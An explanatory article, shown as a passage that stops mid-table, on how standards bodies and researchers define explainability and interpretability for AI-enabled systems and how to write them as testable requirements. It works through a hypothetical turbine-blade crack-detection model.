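# Explainability and interpretability as measurable qualities of AI-enabled systems

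## What does it mean to call explainability a quality of a system?

Explainability is the property of a system containing artificial intelligence (AI) that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its decisions, or what its output means, from the model or the output itself. Standards bodies word these definitions differently and do not all draw the line between the two terms in the same place. Engineers treat both as desirable qualities of a system, alongside reliability, safety and maintainability. Calling explainability a quality in this sense is a claim that a team can specify it, design for it, and measure whether the finished system has it.

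*Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* (Pons and Ozkaya, 2019) defines an AI-enabled system as a software system with one or more AI components, which engineers have to develop, deploy and sustain along with the other software and hardware. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) defines it by its tasks, as a computer system that uses AI techniques for work such as image analysis, prediction or autonomous control. The first definition is more useful here because it allows for failures that start in a lens, a cable or a screen layout, though the system's parts should also include its operators.

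In a hypothetical workshop that overhauls jet engines, a camera photographs every turbine blade. An image model trained on several thousand labelled photographs gives each picture a crack score between 0 and 1, and software flags the blade on a screen when the score passes a threshold. A human inspector looks at each flag and either accepts it, which sends the blade for repair, or overrides it. The model is one component of this system, along with the optics, lighting, ordinary software, a written procedure and the inspector.

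### Quality attributes, and reliability as the model case

The functions of the blade system are photographing, scoring and flagging. A quality attribute is a property that lets stakeholders judge how well the system performs these functions. Engineers also call quality attributes "-ilities" because many of their names end that way. Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, counts usability, reliability, suitability, maintainability, accessibility and sustainability among the common ones. Pons and Ozkaya add that a specification should make each attribute quantifiable on some practical scale, which matters a good deal for explainability. They also point out that no design can maximise every attribute at once, so engineers have to choose between them. Each attribute has its own structural requirements; a system that is easy to modify,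 for instance, has few interactions between its elements.

All this works best for reliability. The International Electrotechnical Commission's Electropedia defines *reliability* (2015) as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval", under stated conditions. The interval has a unit that suits the item, such as calendar time, operating cycles or distance run. A second Electropedia entry defines *reliability* as a measure, R(t1, t2), the probability that the item performs as required from t1 to t2. Engineers write R(t) when the interval starts at zero. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' entry *Reliability*, one can calculate this probability from the observed failures of the item, or of comparable items, over the interval.

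Suppose the workshop requires R(1,000) of at least 0.95 for its camera unit, with use counted in inspections and the hangar between 10 and 30 °C. Engineers run 200 units through 1,000 inspections each, and 8 fail. The estimate is 192/200, or 0.96, which meets the requirement, but with only 200 units the margin is too small to be confident that the true reliability does too. Someone also has to define failure before the test, which is why SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from the systems engineering body of knowledge, requires an explicit definition of the function.

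Even reliability, the model case, has no single definition. Mesmer (2025) compared definitions across disciplines and found that engineers mostly mean performance without failure, while psychologists mean the likelihood of getting the same result again. A crack model that gives one photograph the same wrong score every time is reliable in the psychologist's sense but not in the engineer's. Other attributes are even less clearly defined. Boehm (2018), in *System Qualities (SQs) Ontology, Tradespace and Affordability (SQOTA), Phase 6*, treats "ilities", system qualities and non-functional requirements as names for one thing and calls them weakly and inconsistently defined. An unsettled definition therefore does not by itself disqualify explainability from the list of system qualities, but the lack of a unit and a test is a more serious gap.

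### The algorithm, the system and the people

The quality can be looked for at three levels of analysis, which the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of American universities, distinguishes in its *Archimedes Workshop 2024 Workshop Report* (2024). At the level of the algorithm, engineers check whether the results are correct and unbiased, for example by counting how many of the cracked blades in a set of photographs new to the model score above the threshold. At the level of the AI-enabled system, they check whether the whole system behaves as required, for example whether the flag appears against the right blade even when the lens is dirty. At the level of people and technology together, they check whether inspectors find more cracks with the system than without it, and whether inspectors still examine the blades properly after six months of accepting flags. SERC regards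 the first two levels as relatively well understood and supported by existing assurance tools, and the third as the one that needs new methods.

Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. Cummings gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The vision software struggled to identify the threat, an algorithmic fault. But the designers had also chosen not to alert the safety driver when that happened, and had given the car no way to detect that the driver was distracted. Improving the classifier was therefore only one possible fix. Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle write in *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), that most real-world AI works inside a socio-technical system, and that its value depends as much on how an organisation deploys it as on what the AI can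 do.

The same holds for explanations. An explanation of a crack score may describe the model accurately and still be useless because the screen shows it too small or the inspector has only four seconds to inspect each blade.

### Why learned components put explainability on the list

Engineers had little reason to list explainability as a separate quality of older AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets aside procedural AI, its term for programs in which people wrote the rules, as "just software". If the blade system flagged every dark line longer than 2 mm, an engineer could explain any flag by reading the rule. A machine-learning model has no such rule. Training automatically adjusts the model's parameters, of which a vision model may have hundreds of millions, until its outputs fit the examples.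 Each coefficient in an ordinary regression usually has a meaning in terms of the problem, but the Department of Defense notes that a learned model's parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation, and that this challenges established test practice.

A good test record may be enough to justify trust in a component without an understanding of its inner workings, if the test results carry over to new conditions. The National Academies trace aircrews' confidence in earlier aircraft systems to extensive testing and operational use, which taught people how the hardware and software could fail, what a failure looked like in the cockpit and what to do about it. Pilots did not have to read source code. The Department of Defense doubts that test results carry over for many AI components, whose outputs can shift with small changes in the input and depend in complex ways on the training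 data. When testing covers fewer of the conditions a component will face, engineers want a second source of evidence, and an accurate explanation could be one.

Pons and Ozkaya, of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, list explainability as one of five priority attributes for AI in the public sector. The others are security, privacy, data centricity (designing the software around how its data behave) and sustainability (keeping software, data and model compatible as each changes at its own rate). Their examples come from medical software. A clinician needs enough information to feel confident in a recommended treatment, and a patient will doubt a clinician who cannot give a reason for it. According to Pons and Ozkaya, when the stakes are legal or ethical and analysts cannot trace which features led to a prediction, the system often never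 goes into use.

That is a position paper from 2019, before large language models came into wide use, and no survey or experiment supports its choice of five. The 2025 guidebook shows that the underlying complaint has lasted. The paper states that quality attributes should be quantifiable but gives no measure for explainability. The accompanying slides list three design recommendations for explainability, and two of them (separate changes to the model from changes to the rest of the system, and make it easy to deploy a retrained model) appear word for word under security and sustainability. Only the third, to offer several ways of communicating the output, is specific to explanation.

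Cummings's revision of the "-ilities" for embedded AI came four years later and has a different shape. It adapts three traditional attributes and adds two new ones, with eleven needs spread across them:

| Attribute | Status | What it would require of the blade system |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | adapted | Inspectors can see where the model's competence ends |
| Suitability | adapted | The workshop knows which later steps suffer if the model fails |
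| Sustainability | adapted | Staff log odd behaviour and know when to retrain the model |
| Auditability | new | Someone periodically examines the data and the model for bias and drift |
| Passive vulnerability | new | Engineers look for small changes to a scene that could fool the model |

Explainability has no row in the table. Cummings places it among the requirements, where a team must decide whether and how the AI should be explainable to its actual users, especially those under time pressure and with different levels of training. Cummings also describes an "explainability gap" and considers it important. Most work on explanation serves experts, and little serves users. Outside evaluators who cannot understand a system's outcomes cannot be properly confident that it meets its requirements.

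One list treats explainability as a quality in its own right, and the other treats it as a means to usability and certification. On the first view, a system could fail for lack of explanations even if everything else about it was satisfactory. On the second, the workshop could drop the explanations if inspectors worked just as well without them. On either view, somebody has to measure whether the explanations work. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), whose work SERC summarises, combine the two views. They count explainability among the technical properties that make up trustworthiness, alongside reliability and safety, and also describe it as an extra layer through which engineers communicate the other properties to people.

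### Kinds of explanation and the measures that stand in for understanding

An inspector who wants to know why blade 47 was flagged needs a local explanation, which covers a single output. An engineer who has to approve the model for use needs a global explanation, which covers the model's general behaviour. For example, the score might rise for thin dark lines that start at the edge of a blade and barely change for lines under a millimetre.

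For a model with no readable rule, engineers usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate method after training. A common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. In the blade system the inputs are pixels, so the numbers make a heat map over the photograph. The heat map has errors of its own and may highlight the crack when the score depended on a patch of glare beside it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what drove the output.

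A faithful explanation may still not improve the inspector's understanding, which is hard to observe directly. Testers therefore use a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to obtain and stands in for the one that matters. For example, the workshop might ask its inspectors to rate the heat maps from 1 to 5 and get an average of 4.3. This average may have low construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after, because inspectors may be rating how sharp the images look rather than how well they understand the model. The workshop could check whether inspectors who gave high ratings are also better at predicting which cracks the model will miss. Reliability testing also uses proxies, such as hours in a test chamber in place of hours in a hangar, but there the difference is between two sets of physical conditions, and engineers know a fair amount about how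 to account for it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of the interest in explanations comes from the hope that they will make people trust AI. SERC's *AI4SE 2023 Report* (2025), on a workshop about AI and systems engineering, names explainability and interpretability as key to user trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, Szajnfarber (2024) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which everyday speech conflates. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, a definition taken from Lee and See's 2004 work on automation. Trustworthiness is the artefact's ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can verify, a wording from a 2022 international technical specification.

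Either can exist without the other. SERC cites surveys from the DLR group in which about half of 1,000 German respondents would not use an autonomous vehicle or were unsure, and 85% of 1,107 Americans were fearful or unsure of self-driving technology. Few of these people can have ridden in such a vehicle, so their answers are little evidence of how well the vehicles drove. In the opposite case, an inspector accepts every flag because the screen looks professional.

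People also trust a system for different reasons. In Szajnfarber's account, a developer wants to see the accuracy or the mathematics, a domain expert wants the tool to agree with their own judgement often enough, and an end user wants a reputable third party to have certified it. For the blade system, the developer would be the model's programmer, the expert would be the inspector, and the end user would perhaps be the airline that gets the engine back. The expert's method works only while the AI does a job that the expert could do alone. If the workshop bought a model to decide which engines across a fleet should come in first, no inspector would have their own answer to compare with the model's.

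A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is good. If the model misses one crack in five, an explanation that reassures inspectors does harm. Trust is also only an attitude, so testers have to separately observe reliance, which is what the inspector does with a flag.

### Explainable to whom?

Once the requirement for the camera unit names a function, an interval and a set of conditions, anyone can count the failures and get the same number. People decide what "as required" means, but they do so before the test begins.

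How explainable a system is depends on who needs the explanation. The same heat map may show a developer that the model reacts to glare and show an inspector where to point the lamp, but be useless to an accident investigator who needs to know which version of the model was running two years ago. The DLR researchers warn that an explanation can fail because the explainer and the recipient lack shared knowledge, or because of an individual's expectations. Pons and Ozkaya observe that interpreting a model's output often requires advanced training in statistics and in a second discipline, which few inspectors will have.

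Explainability can be measured even though it depends on the audience. Usability also depends on the user, and engineers test it by specifying a group of users and a task. A statement about explainability similarly needs to specify who the audience is, what they should be able to work out, and how long they have to do it. An explainability score is incomplete without an audience, just as a reliability figure is incomplete without a time interval.

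## How do standards and engineering bodies define explainability and interpretability?

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that gives detailed definitions and guidance on making AI systems explainable. ISO/IEC (2025) defines explainability relative to "a given human audience", who must be able to understand why the system behaves as it does. Behaviour here covers a single decision, a preference among possible decisions, and statistics about all the decisions together, such as the share of blades that the system flags.

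ISO/IEC uses explainability as an umbrella term, partly to help organisations comply with regulations, which may use the word explainability, interpretability or transparency. It acknowledges that some groups call the same concept interpretability, and it does not distinguish between the two. It does exclude transparency and AI literacy.

One flag from the turbine-blade system is enough to compare this definition with the others. The crack model scores the photograph of blade 47 at 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80, and the screen shows a flag with a heat map over a thin dark line. The flag is correct, because the line is a 3 mm crack and the workshop's procedure is to send any crack over 2 mm for repair. Later, an engineer edits the photograph. Painting out the crack lowers the score only to 0.88, but painting out a patch of glare beside the crack lowers it to 0.35. Other ways of editing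 the picture give similar scores, so the model flagged the blade because of the glare.

### Rationale and justification

Under ISO/IEC TS 6254, a reason for a decision can be a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not it affected the system. The rationale for flagging blade 47 is the patch of glare. A justification is that the blade has a 3 mm crack, where the limit is 2 mm. This is true and would satisfy the airline, but the crack contributed almost nothing to the score.

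In the same vocabulary, an explanation is the result of expressing a rationale or justification in a way that humans can understand. An interpretation is what a person has after understanding an explanation, but people can also form an interpretation just by watching. An inspector who notices over several months that flags cluster on shiny blades has formed a fairly good one this way. A tester can examine an explanation on the screen, but has to question or observe the inspector to learn about the interpretation.

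There are good reasons to accept justifications as explanations. ISO/IEC lists being able to defend their own actions to other people among the things users want, and one of its examples is a doctor who has to tell a patient about a serious illness. It also allows an explanation for an end user, such as a loan applicant, to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Several paths often lead from the inputs to the same output, and the applicant benefits most from learning which inputs they can change. An explanation in terms of the system's own characteristics is more useful to a developer who wants to repair the system.

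The inspector's position is closer to the developer's than to the loan applicant's. After reading "3 mm crack", an inspector will expect the model to find the next 3 mm crack, including one on a dull blade with no glare. The justification doesn't support that expectation. An engineer who reports that the system gives reasons should state what kind of reasons they are.

### Behavioural accuracy and simulatability

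Two other terms in ISO/IEC TS 6254 come closer to being measurements. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. The definition contains no formula, but a rate of agreement is the obvious candidate. Suppose the workshop explains its model with the rule "the system flags dark lines longer than 2 mm" and applies both to 500 photographs. The model flags 60 and the rule flags 55, with 50 in common. They disagree on 15 photographs, so the agreement is 485/500, or 97%.

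That figure makes the rule look better than it is. Because most blades are sound, a rule that never flagged anything would still agree with the model on 440 photographs, or 88%. It is more informative that the rule about dark lines reproduces 50 of the model's 60 flags, or 83%. Anyone who quotes behavioural accuracy should also say how common flags are.

A high score would also not show that the rule describes what drives the model's output. Blade 47 counts as a success for the rule about dark lines because the rule and the model both flag it. But if the workshop's lamp usually produces glare beside a crack, a rule about cracks will usually match the output of a model that responds to glare. The two will disagree only on photographs that show a crack or glare without the other, and the test set may contain few of these.

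Simulatability is the ability of people to apply the criteria in the information provided in their heads and obtain the output. Measuring it requires a person, whereas a computer can measure behavioural accuracy by applying the rule. The two need separate measurements because an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. A formula with 400 weighted terms might reproduce 499 of the 500 decisions, but no inspector could work through it mentally. The rule about dark lines is easy to apply but wrong more often.

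Heat maps fit both definitions badly. The heat map for blade 47 shows a location but gives no criterion, such as how long or dark a line must be, so it does not imply any outcome for blade 48. A tester would have to ask inspectors what rule they take from the heat maps and then score that rule. This is awkward for systems that work on images, because heat maps are among the most common explanations available for them.

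### Interpretability as a property of a model

ISO/IEC TS 6254 treats explainability as the umbrella term but uses "intrinsic interpretability" for a property of the model alone. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its structure or content contains its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. Access to the model's contents is not enough, and ISO/IEC notes that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify.

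The same vocabulary has separate terms for two things that engineers call a black box. A closed box is one from which people can obtain only the outputs programmatically, while an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. The workshop's crack model is opaque, but it isn't closed, because the workshop keeps it on its own server and can read every parameter. A supplier's list of ten inspection rules running on a remote machine would be closed, even though anyone who saw the rules could follow them. Analysis tools might help the workshop understand its model, but it would need a better contract to see the supplier's rules.

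Some researchers would reserve the word "interpretable" for models that need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin reasoned that a post-hoc explanation cannot agree with its model everywhere, because if it did, it would equal the model and could replace it. On this view, the crack model is not interpretable, and adding a heat map would not make it interpretable. An engineer would instead measure the interpretability of the model itself, for instance by counting its rules.

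The argument is strongest for explanations of a whole model, because an explanation of a single flag only has to be right about that flag and does not have to agree with the model everywhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Rudin disputes that this trade-off is general, particularly for tabular data with meaningful columns. Photographs of blades are a harder case, since a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

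In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton questioned whether interpretability is a single property. Lipton distinguished the transparency of a model from post-hoc explanation of its outputs, and divided transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can step through all of it in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns what people understand about the training procedure. A list of 3,000 inspection rules could be decomposable, because each rule makes sense, but too long to simulate. Lipton concluded that linear models and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

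Lipton applies simulatability to the model, while ISO/IEC applies it to whatever information people receive, so the two definitions give opposite results for blade 47. An inspector who has the one-line rule about dark lines can work out in a second or two that the system will flag the blade, so the output is simulatable in ISO/IEC's sense. The crack model is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, because nobody could do its calculations by hand in a working life.

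### What, how and why

In the trustworthiness chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST separates three terms by the question each can answer: what happened in the system (transparency), how the system made a decision (explainability), and why it made that decision and what that means to the user (interpretability). For blade 47, the log records that a specific version of the model scored a specific photograph at 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80, which answers "what". The answer to "how" is that the network responded mainly to a bright patch near the edge of the blade. The answer to "why" might be that the system has found signs of a crack and the inspector should look at the edge under a lamp.

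The questions overlap more than this scheme implies, since "because of the glare" answers both "how" and "why". NIST's fuller definitions are easier to tell apart. Explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and interpretability to the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. An engineer could measure explainability by comparing a description of the model with what the model does, and interpretability by asking inspectors what a score of 0.91 means. Many would probably answer that there is a 91% chance of a crack, which is wrong unless someone has calibrated the scores to behave like probabilities. An inspector can make this mistake while knowing exactly what produced the score, so a test based on NIST's definition of interpretability would reveal it, but one based on ISO/IEC's definition of explainability, which concerns reasons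 for behaviour, might not.

NIST also states its underlying assumption that people perceive negative risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. Blade 47 is a counterexample, because an inspector who learns about the glare understands the system better and has good reason to consider it riskier. A fall in perceived risk is therefore a poor measure of explainability or interpretability. NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

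NIST's earlier *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) instead lists properties that an explainable system should have. These properties are easier to turn into separate checks.

| Principle | What an engineer would check | Blade 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Evidence or reasons accompany the output | Passes, because a heat map appears with the flag |
| Meaningful | The individual user can understand them | Passes if the inspector can tell what the heat map points to |
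| Explanation accuracy | They correctly reflect how the system produced the output | Fails, because the heat map covers the crack and the score came from the glare |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence | Fails if the engineers designed it for photographs without glare |

The failure on explanation accuracy is the clearest conflict with ISO/IEC TS 6254. If the screen showed the caption "3 mm crack, limit 2 mm" instead of the heat map, the caption would count as an explanation under ISO/IEC's vocabulary because it expresses a justification, but it would be inaccurate under NIST's principle because it does not reflect the process that generated the flag. Both results follow from the wording of the documents, so more data about the model would not change them.

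NIST and ISO/IEC also disagree, to a lesser extent, about whether the system must supply the explanation. NIST's principles require the system to give reasons along with its outcomes, while ISO/IEC's concept also covers methods that let people form their own interpretations. If the workshop replaced its model with five readable rules and pinned them to the wall, inspectors could work out the reason for every flag. The system would then count as explainable under ISO/IEC's concept, but it would not meet NIST's principle until the screen showed the reason with each flag.

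The principle about knowledge limits is closer to a requirement for safe operation, since it does not require the system to give reasons. It is perhaps the simplest of the four to test. An engineer can give the system photographs with blur or glare, or a picture of a spanner, and count how often it declines to give a score.

### The same two words with their meanings exchanged

In *Insights from Multidisciplinary Research on Assessment of AI Systems*, Mesmer, Menon and colleagues at the University of Alabama in Huntsville reviewed how academic, industrial and government sources use these terms. They concluded that explainable AI aims to answer the user's questions, while interpretable machine learning aims at understanding the model and its operation in general. In their scheme, transparent machine learning concerns the training procedure, where the parameters come from, and the process that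 governs predictions.

This nearly reverses NIST's usage, in which explainability concerns the mechanism and interpretability concerns what the output means for the user. Suppose the inspector wants to know where to look. The heat map for blade 47 shows this but not how the model operates in general, so in the Huntsville scheme the flag is explainable and the model is not interpretable. Under NIST's framework, the flag is interpretable because the heat map helps the inspector understand what the output means for the job, but it is not explainable because the heat map misrepresents the mechanism. Two engineers who agree on every fact about blade 47 could therefore file contradictory reports if they use different definitions.

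Federal agencies add further variants. Mesmer and colleagues present four of their statements as similar ideas, but each would send an engineer to collect different evidence:

- The Department of Energy describes explainability as the ability to understand the mechanics of learning algorithms, so the evidence would be what an expert knows about the network.
- The Department of Defense statement, from a 2016 research call, speaks of enabling users to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI. Here the evidence would be how far the inspector's trust matches the system's performance.
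- NASA requires a clear statement of whether, when and how an AI system is involved, as well as explainable logic and decisions. A label on the screen would meet the first part.
- The Department of Homeland Security asks for substantiated assessments of risk, harm and benefit, which could be complete before the camera takes a single photograph.

The Department of Defense definition is the most demanding for the workshop because it requires a result beyond understanding. An inspector who understood the heat map perfectly but accepted every flag would count against the system.

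### Transparency in the quality model

Engineers listing quality requirements often start from a quality model, a published set of characteristics they can use to check that the list is complete. The model for AI systems in ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023) has no entry for explainability, so a team could work through every entry without including a measure of it. Explainability appears in a note about reducing risk to society, alongside accountability, fairness, privacy and labour practices. Transparency does have an entry, under usability for assessing the product and under satisfaction for assessing the product in use.

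The definition of transparency differs slightly between ISO/IEC documents, and the differences affect what an engineer would count. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines it as a property of a system that appropriate information about it is "made available" to relevant stakeholders. A file on a shared drive could meet that definition. ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses "communicated" instead, so the information has to reach the inspector. ISO/IEC 25059 also uses "communicated" but refers to the degree to which this happens, which could be expressed as a number. If the workshop listed 20 facts that inspectors ought to have about the training data, test results and known limits, and 14 of them had reached the inspectors, the degree would be 0.7. The standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792; ISO/IEC, 2025) specifies the kinds of information that a team could use to draw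 up such a list.

Even with a score of 20 out of 20, the inspector would still not know why blade 47 was flagged. ISO/IEC 25059 describes transparent systems as ones that document, log or display their internal processes, with the data traceable at each step. Good logs would record which photograph went in, which model version scored it and what came out. The standard notes that transparency assists with explainability, and these logs would do so to the extent that they would help an engineer find the glare problem. But the model's calculation of 0.91 from the pixels would still be a long list of numbers.

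The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, went out for a vote that ended on 12 March 2026. It keeps the definition of transparency but lists it under "interaction capability", the new name for the usability group. It adds an entry for environmental sustainability but still has none for explainability. ISO/IEC's own description of the draft lists explainability among the things the model accounts for, which seems inconsistent with the table of characteristics. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page for software architects, a final draft will replace the 2023 edition. A working group is still revising the companion document that supplies measures for the model's characteristics, according to ISO/IEC. Unless the final text differs from the draft, engineers will have to look elsewhere for a measure of explainability.

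### One change, scored up and down

The definitions can differ on whether a system has improved, as well as on whether it passes. Suppose the engineers replace the heat map for blade 47 with a correct one that highlights the glare. The explanation now passes on explanation accuracy, as NIST defines it, where the old one failed. But the inspector, who has only a few seconds per blade, now sees a highlighted bright patch with no crack in it and may override a correct flag. The explanation has probably become less meaningful to the inspector, and the output harder to interpret in the sense NIST's framework uses. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the result depends on the audience, since a developer will understand the system's reasons better than before and an untrained inspector may not.

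Restoring the old heat map would reverse all of these changes. The engineers could avoid the choice by replacing the model with one retrained on photographs with varied lighting until its score depended on the crack. "A 3 mm crack" would then be both the rationale and the justification, and an accurate heat map would show the inspector where to look, although Rudin would still call the model uninterpretable.

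## How is explainability written as a requirement that a system can fail?

Suppose the workshop orders a retrained crack model under a contract that says "the system shall be explainable". The supplier delivers a model that shows a heat map with every flag. The inspectors cannot interpret the heat maps and want to reject the delivery, but the supplier points out that every flag comes with an explanation. The contract cannot settle the dispute because it does not specify who must understand the system or what they must understand about it.

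Requirements engineers usually treat explainability as a non-functional requirement. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022) describes functional requirements as the features a system should include, and non-functional requirements as its qualities and constraints. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) investigated how to elicit, specify and verify explainability, with standardised certification as the long-term aim. The paper found that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability.

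Part of the difficulty is common to all non-functional requirements. Chazette and Schneider (2020) note in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* that people disagree about whether a solution is good enough, and that the answer varies with context. Researchers have also concentrated on asking people what explanations they want. Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026) report in *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems* that there is less work on specifying and validating the resulting requirements, and that the AI specialists they interviewed still handle explainability ad hoc.

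### The blanks in the sentence

Köhl and colleagues' definition, as Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) reproduce it in *In Terms of Explainability*, turns the vague clause into a sentence with blanks. A system is explainable if some means M can produce, in a context C, an explanation of an explanandum X (the thing to be explained) with respect to an aspect Y, for a target group G. Something counts as an explanation only if processing it in that context makes any representative of the group understand X with respect to Y. For the blade system, the workshop might fill in the blanks like this:

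| Blank | What it settles | Entry for the blade system |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum X | What someone has to understand | The system's verdict on a photograph, flag or no flag |
| Aspect Y | Which side of it | The features of the picture that push the score over 0.80 |
| Target group G | Who has to understand it | Inspectors who have completed the workshop's two-day training |
| Context C | Under what circumstances | At the inspection bench, with four seconds per photograph |
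| Means M | Who or what supplies the explanation | A short guide from the supplier and heat maps for 40 past photographs |

Each entry can change the result. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), which contains an earlier version of the definition, gives the example of a navigation system that receives a message about an accident and takes a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction. The message log would explain the detour to an engineer, but the average driver could not read it. A symbol on the map at the accident site would explain the detour to the driver. The means can also be outside the system, such as a printed manual or a human expert. Bohlender and Köhl call a system self-explainable if it produces the explanation itself.

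The word "representative" allows for the members of any group who lack the usual skills. The symbol should not fail the test because one driver cannot read maps. In a contract, however, the supplier could use the word to dismiss every inspector who fails as unrepresentative. The workshop should therefore decide who belongs to the group before the test, for example by using its training records.

The context blank also includes the occasion for the explanation. Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021), in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, distinguish four occasions: training, interaction, debugging and validation. One requirement can hardly cover both interaction, which needs a local explanation within seconds, and validation, which needs a global one that an engineer can spend a week on.

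### Replacing "understand" with something countable

With all five blanks filled in, the sentence still contains the verb "understand", and two people can disagree about whether an inspector understands. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, offer a guideline for this step. They collected candidate properties of well-written explainability requirements from the literature and three developer interviews, had 20 practitioners rank them, and kept ten. One is verifiability, for which the writer should specify measurable criteria such as times, counts or percentages. Another is singularity, meaning each requirement covers only one thing.

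The practitioners also ranked correctness highly, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement matches what users need. A requirement can therefore have all ten properties and still not match those needs.

Obaidi and colleagues also built the guideline into a drafting tool based on a language model. Six practitioners took an average of 1 minute 25 seconds per requirement with the tool, compared with 1 minute 51 seconds without it. They all wrote the unaided requirements first, so practice may explain some of the time saved. Eighteen developers then found no significant difference in quality between the two sets. Nobody built or tested a system from the requirements, so the study shows little about whether the guideline produces requirements that engineers can test.

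The easiest way to make explainability countable is to require a feature, such as "the screen shows a heat map within one second of each flag". An engineer can check this from the log. This approach fits *Towards explainability as a functional requirement* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2024), which classifies explainability as a function, although it is usually treated as a quality. But the supplier in the opening dispute would pass such a test with heat maps that nobody understands. The workshop probably needs one requirement for the feature and another for its effect on inspectors. In the second, the workshop could replace "understand the verdict" with "predict the verdict on a new photograph".

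### The 2026 refinements

Leue and colleagues compared four earlier definitions and proposed a unified one, aimed mainly at systems that explain themselves. They made four changes that affect how a requirement reads.

They separate the system that explains from the system being explained, and give each its own context. In their example, a smart coffee machine refuses an order because it is cleaning itself, and the owner learns the reason later from a phone app. For the blade system, the heat-map software and the crack model could come from different suppliers, and the contract should state which supplier is responsible for a bad explanation. With separate contexts, a requirement can also specify whether the explanation should arrive before, during or after the event.

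Explainability requirements also include a goal. The goals "so that inspectors know where to point the lamp" and "so that inspectors notice when the model is responding to glare" require different explanations of the same flag.

Köhl and colleagues require an explanation to make people understand, but Leue and colleagues only require it to contribute to understanding, because people often need several exchanges before they grasp something. The weaker wording is more realistic but harder to fail, since any small improvement counts as a contribution. It also needs a different test, in which the workshop compares inspectors who have the explanation with inspectors who do not, and the requirement would have to set a minimum difference between them.

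Leue and colleagues' final definition requires "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to understanding. They argue that provable correctness is achievable because an explanation can follow from a model of the system, although they concede that models of the surroundings always simplify. For a learned image model, only some statements can meet this standard. Anyone can rerun the model to prove that blade 47's score drops when the glare is painted out. "The model looks for glare" is a generalisation from such results, though it is more useful to an inspector. Leue and colleagues tried out their requirements only on two invented traffic scenarios, neither of which included a learned component that an engineer had to explain.

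Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include correctness. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, hold that truth and explainability are complementary but different, because science contains high-quality explanations that are wrong. They would call a clear heat map that points to the wrong patch a false explanation, while Leue and colleagues would not call it an explanation. The practical answer is to follow the guideline on singularity and write separate requirements for clarity and correctness, so that a system with clear but false heat maps passes the first and fails the second.

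### An acceptance test with 60 inspectors

The workshop belongs to a company with several hundred trained inspectors at different sites. Its requirement on understanding now reads:

*After studying the supplier's guide and 40 past photographs with their heat maps, at least 80% of trained inspectors shall correctly predict the system's verdict on at least 16 of 20 new photographs, with four seconds for each.*

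The system has flagged 10 of the 20 photographs, and the inspectors do not see which ones. An inspector who always answers "no flag" gets 10 right and fails. An inspector who tosses a coin gets 16 or more right about 0.6% of the time.

The company cannot test everyone, so it draws 60 inspectors at random. If 48 pass, the share in the sample is exactly 80%, but this is weak evidence about the rest. If only 75% of all inspectors could predict the system, 48 or more of the 60 would still pass about 23% of the time. The company therefore also requires the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true share to be above 80%. This bound is the true share at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% probability.

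To find the pass mark, assume that the true share is exactly 80%. Each inspector then fails with probability 0.2, and the probability of exactly k failures among 60 is

C(60, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(60−k),

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k inspectors out of 60. Adding these probabilities from zero failures upwards gives the chance of doing at least that well by luck.

| Failures | Passes | Probability of exactly this result | Probability of this result or better |
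|---|---|---|---|
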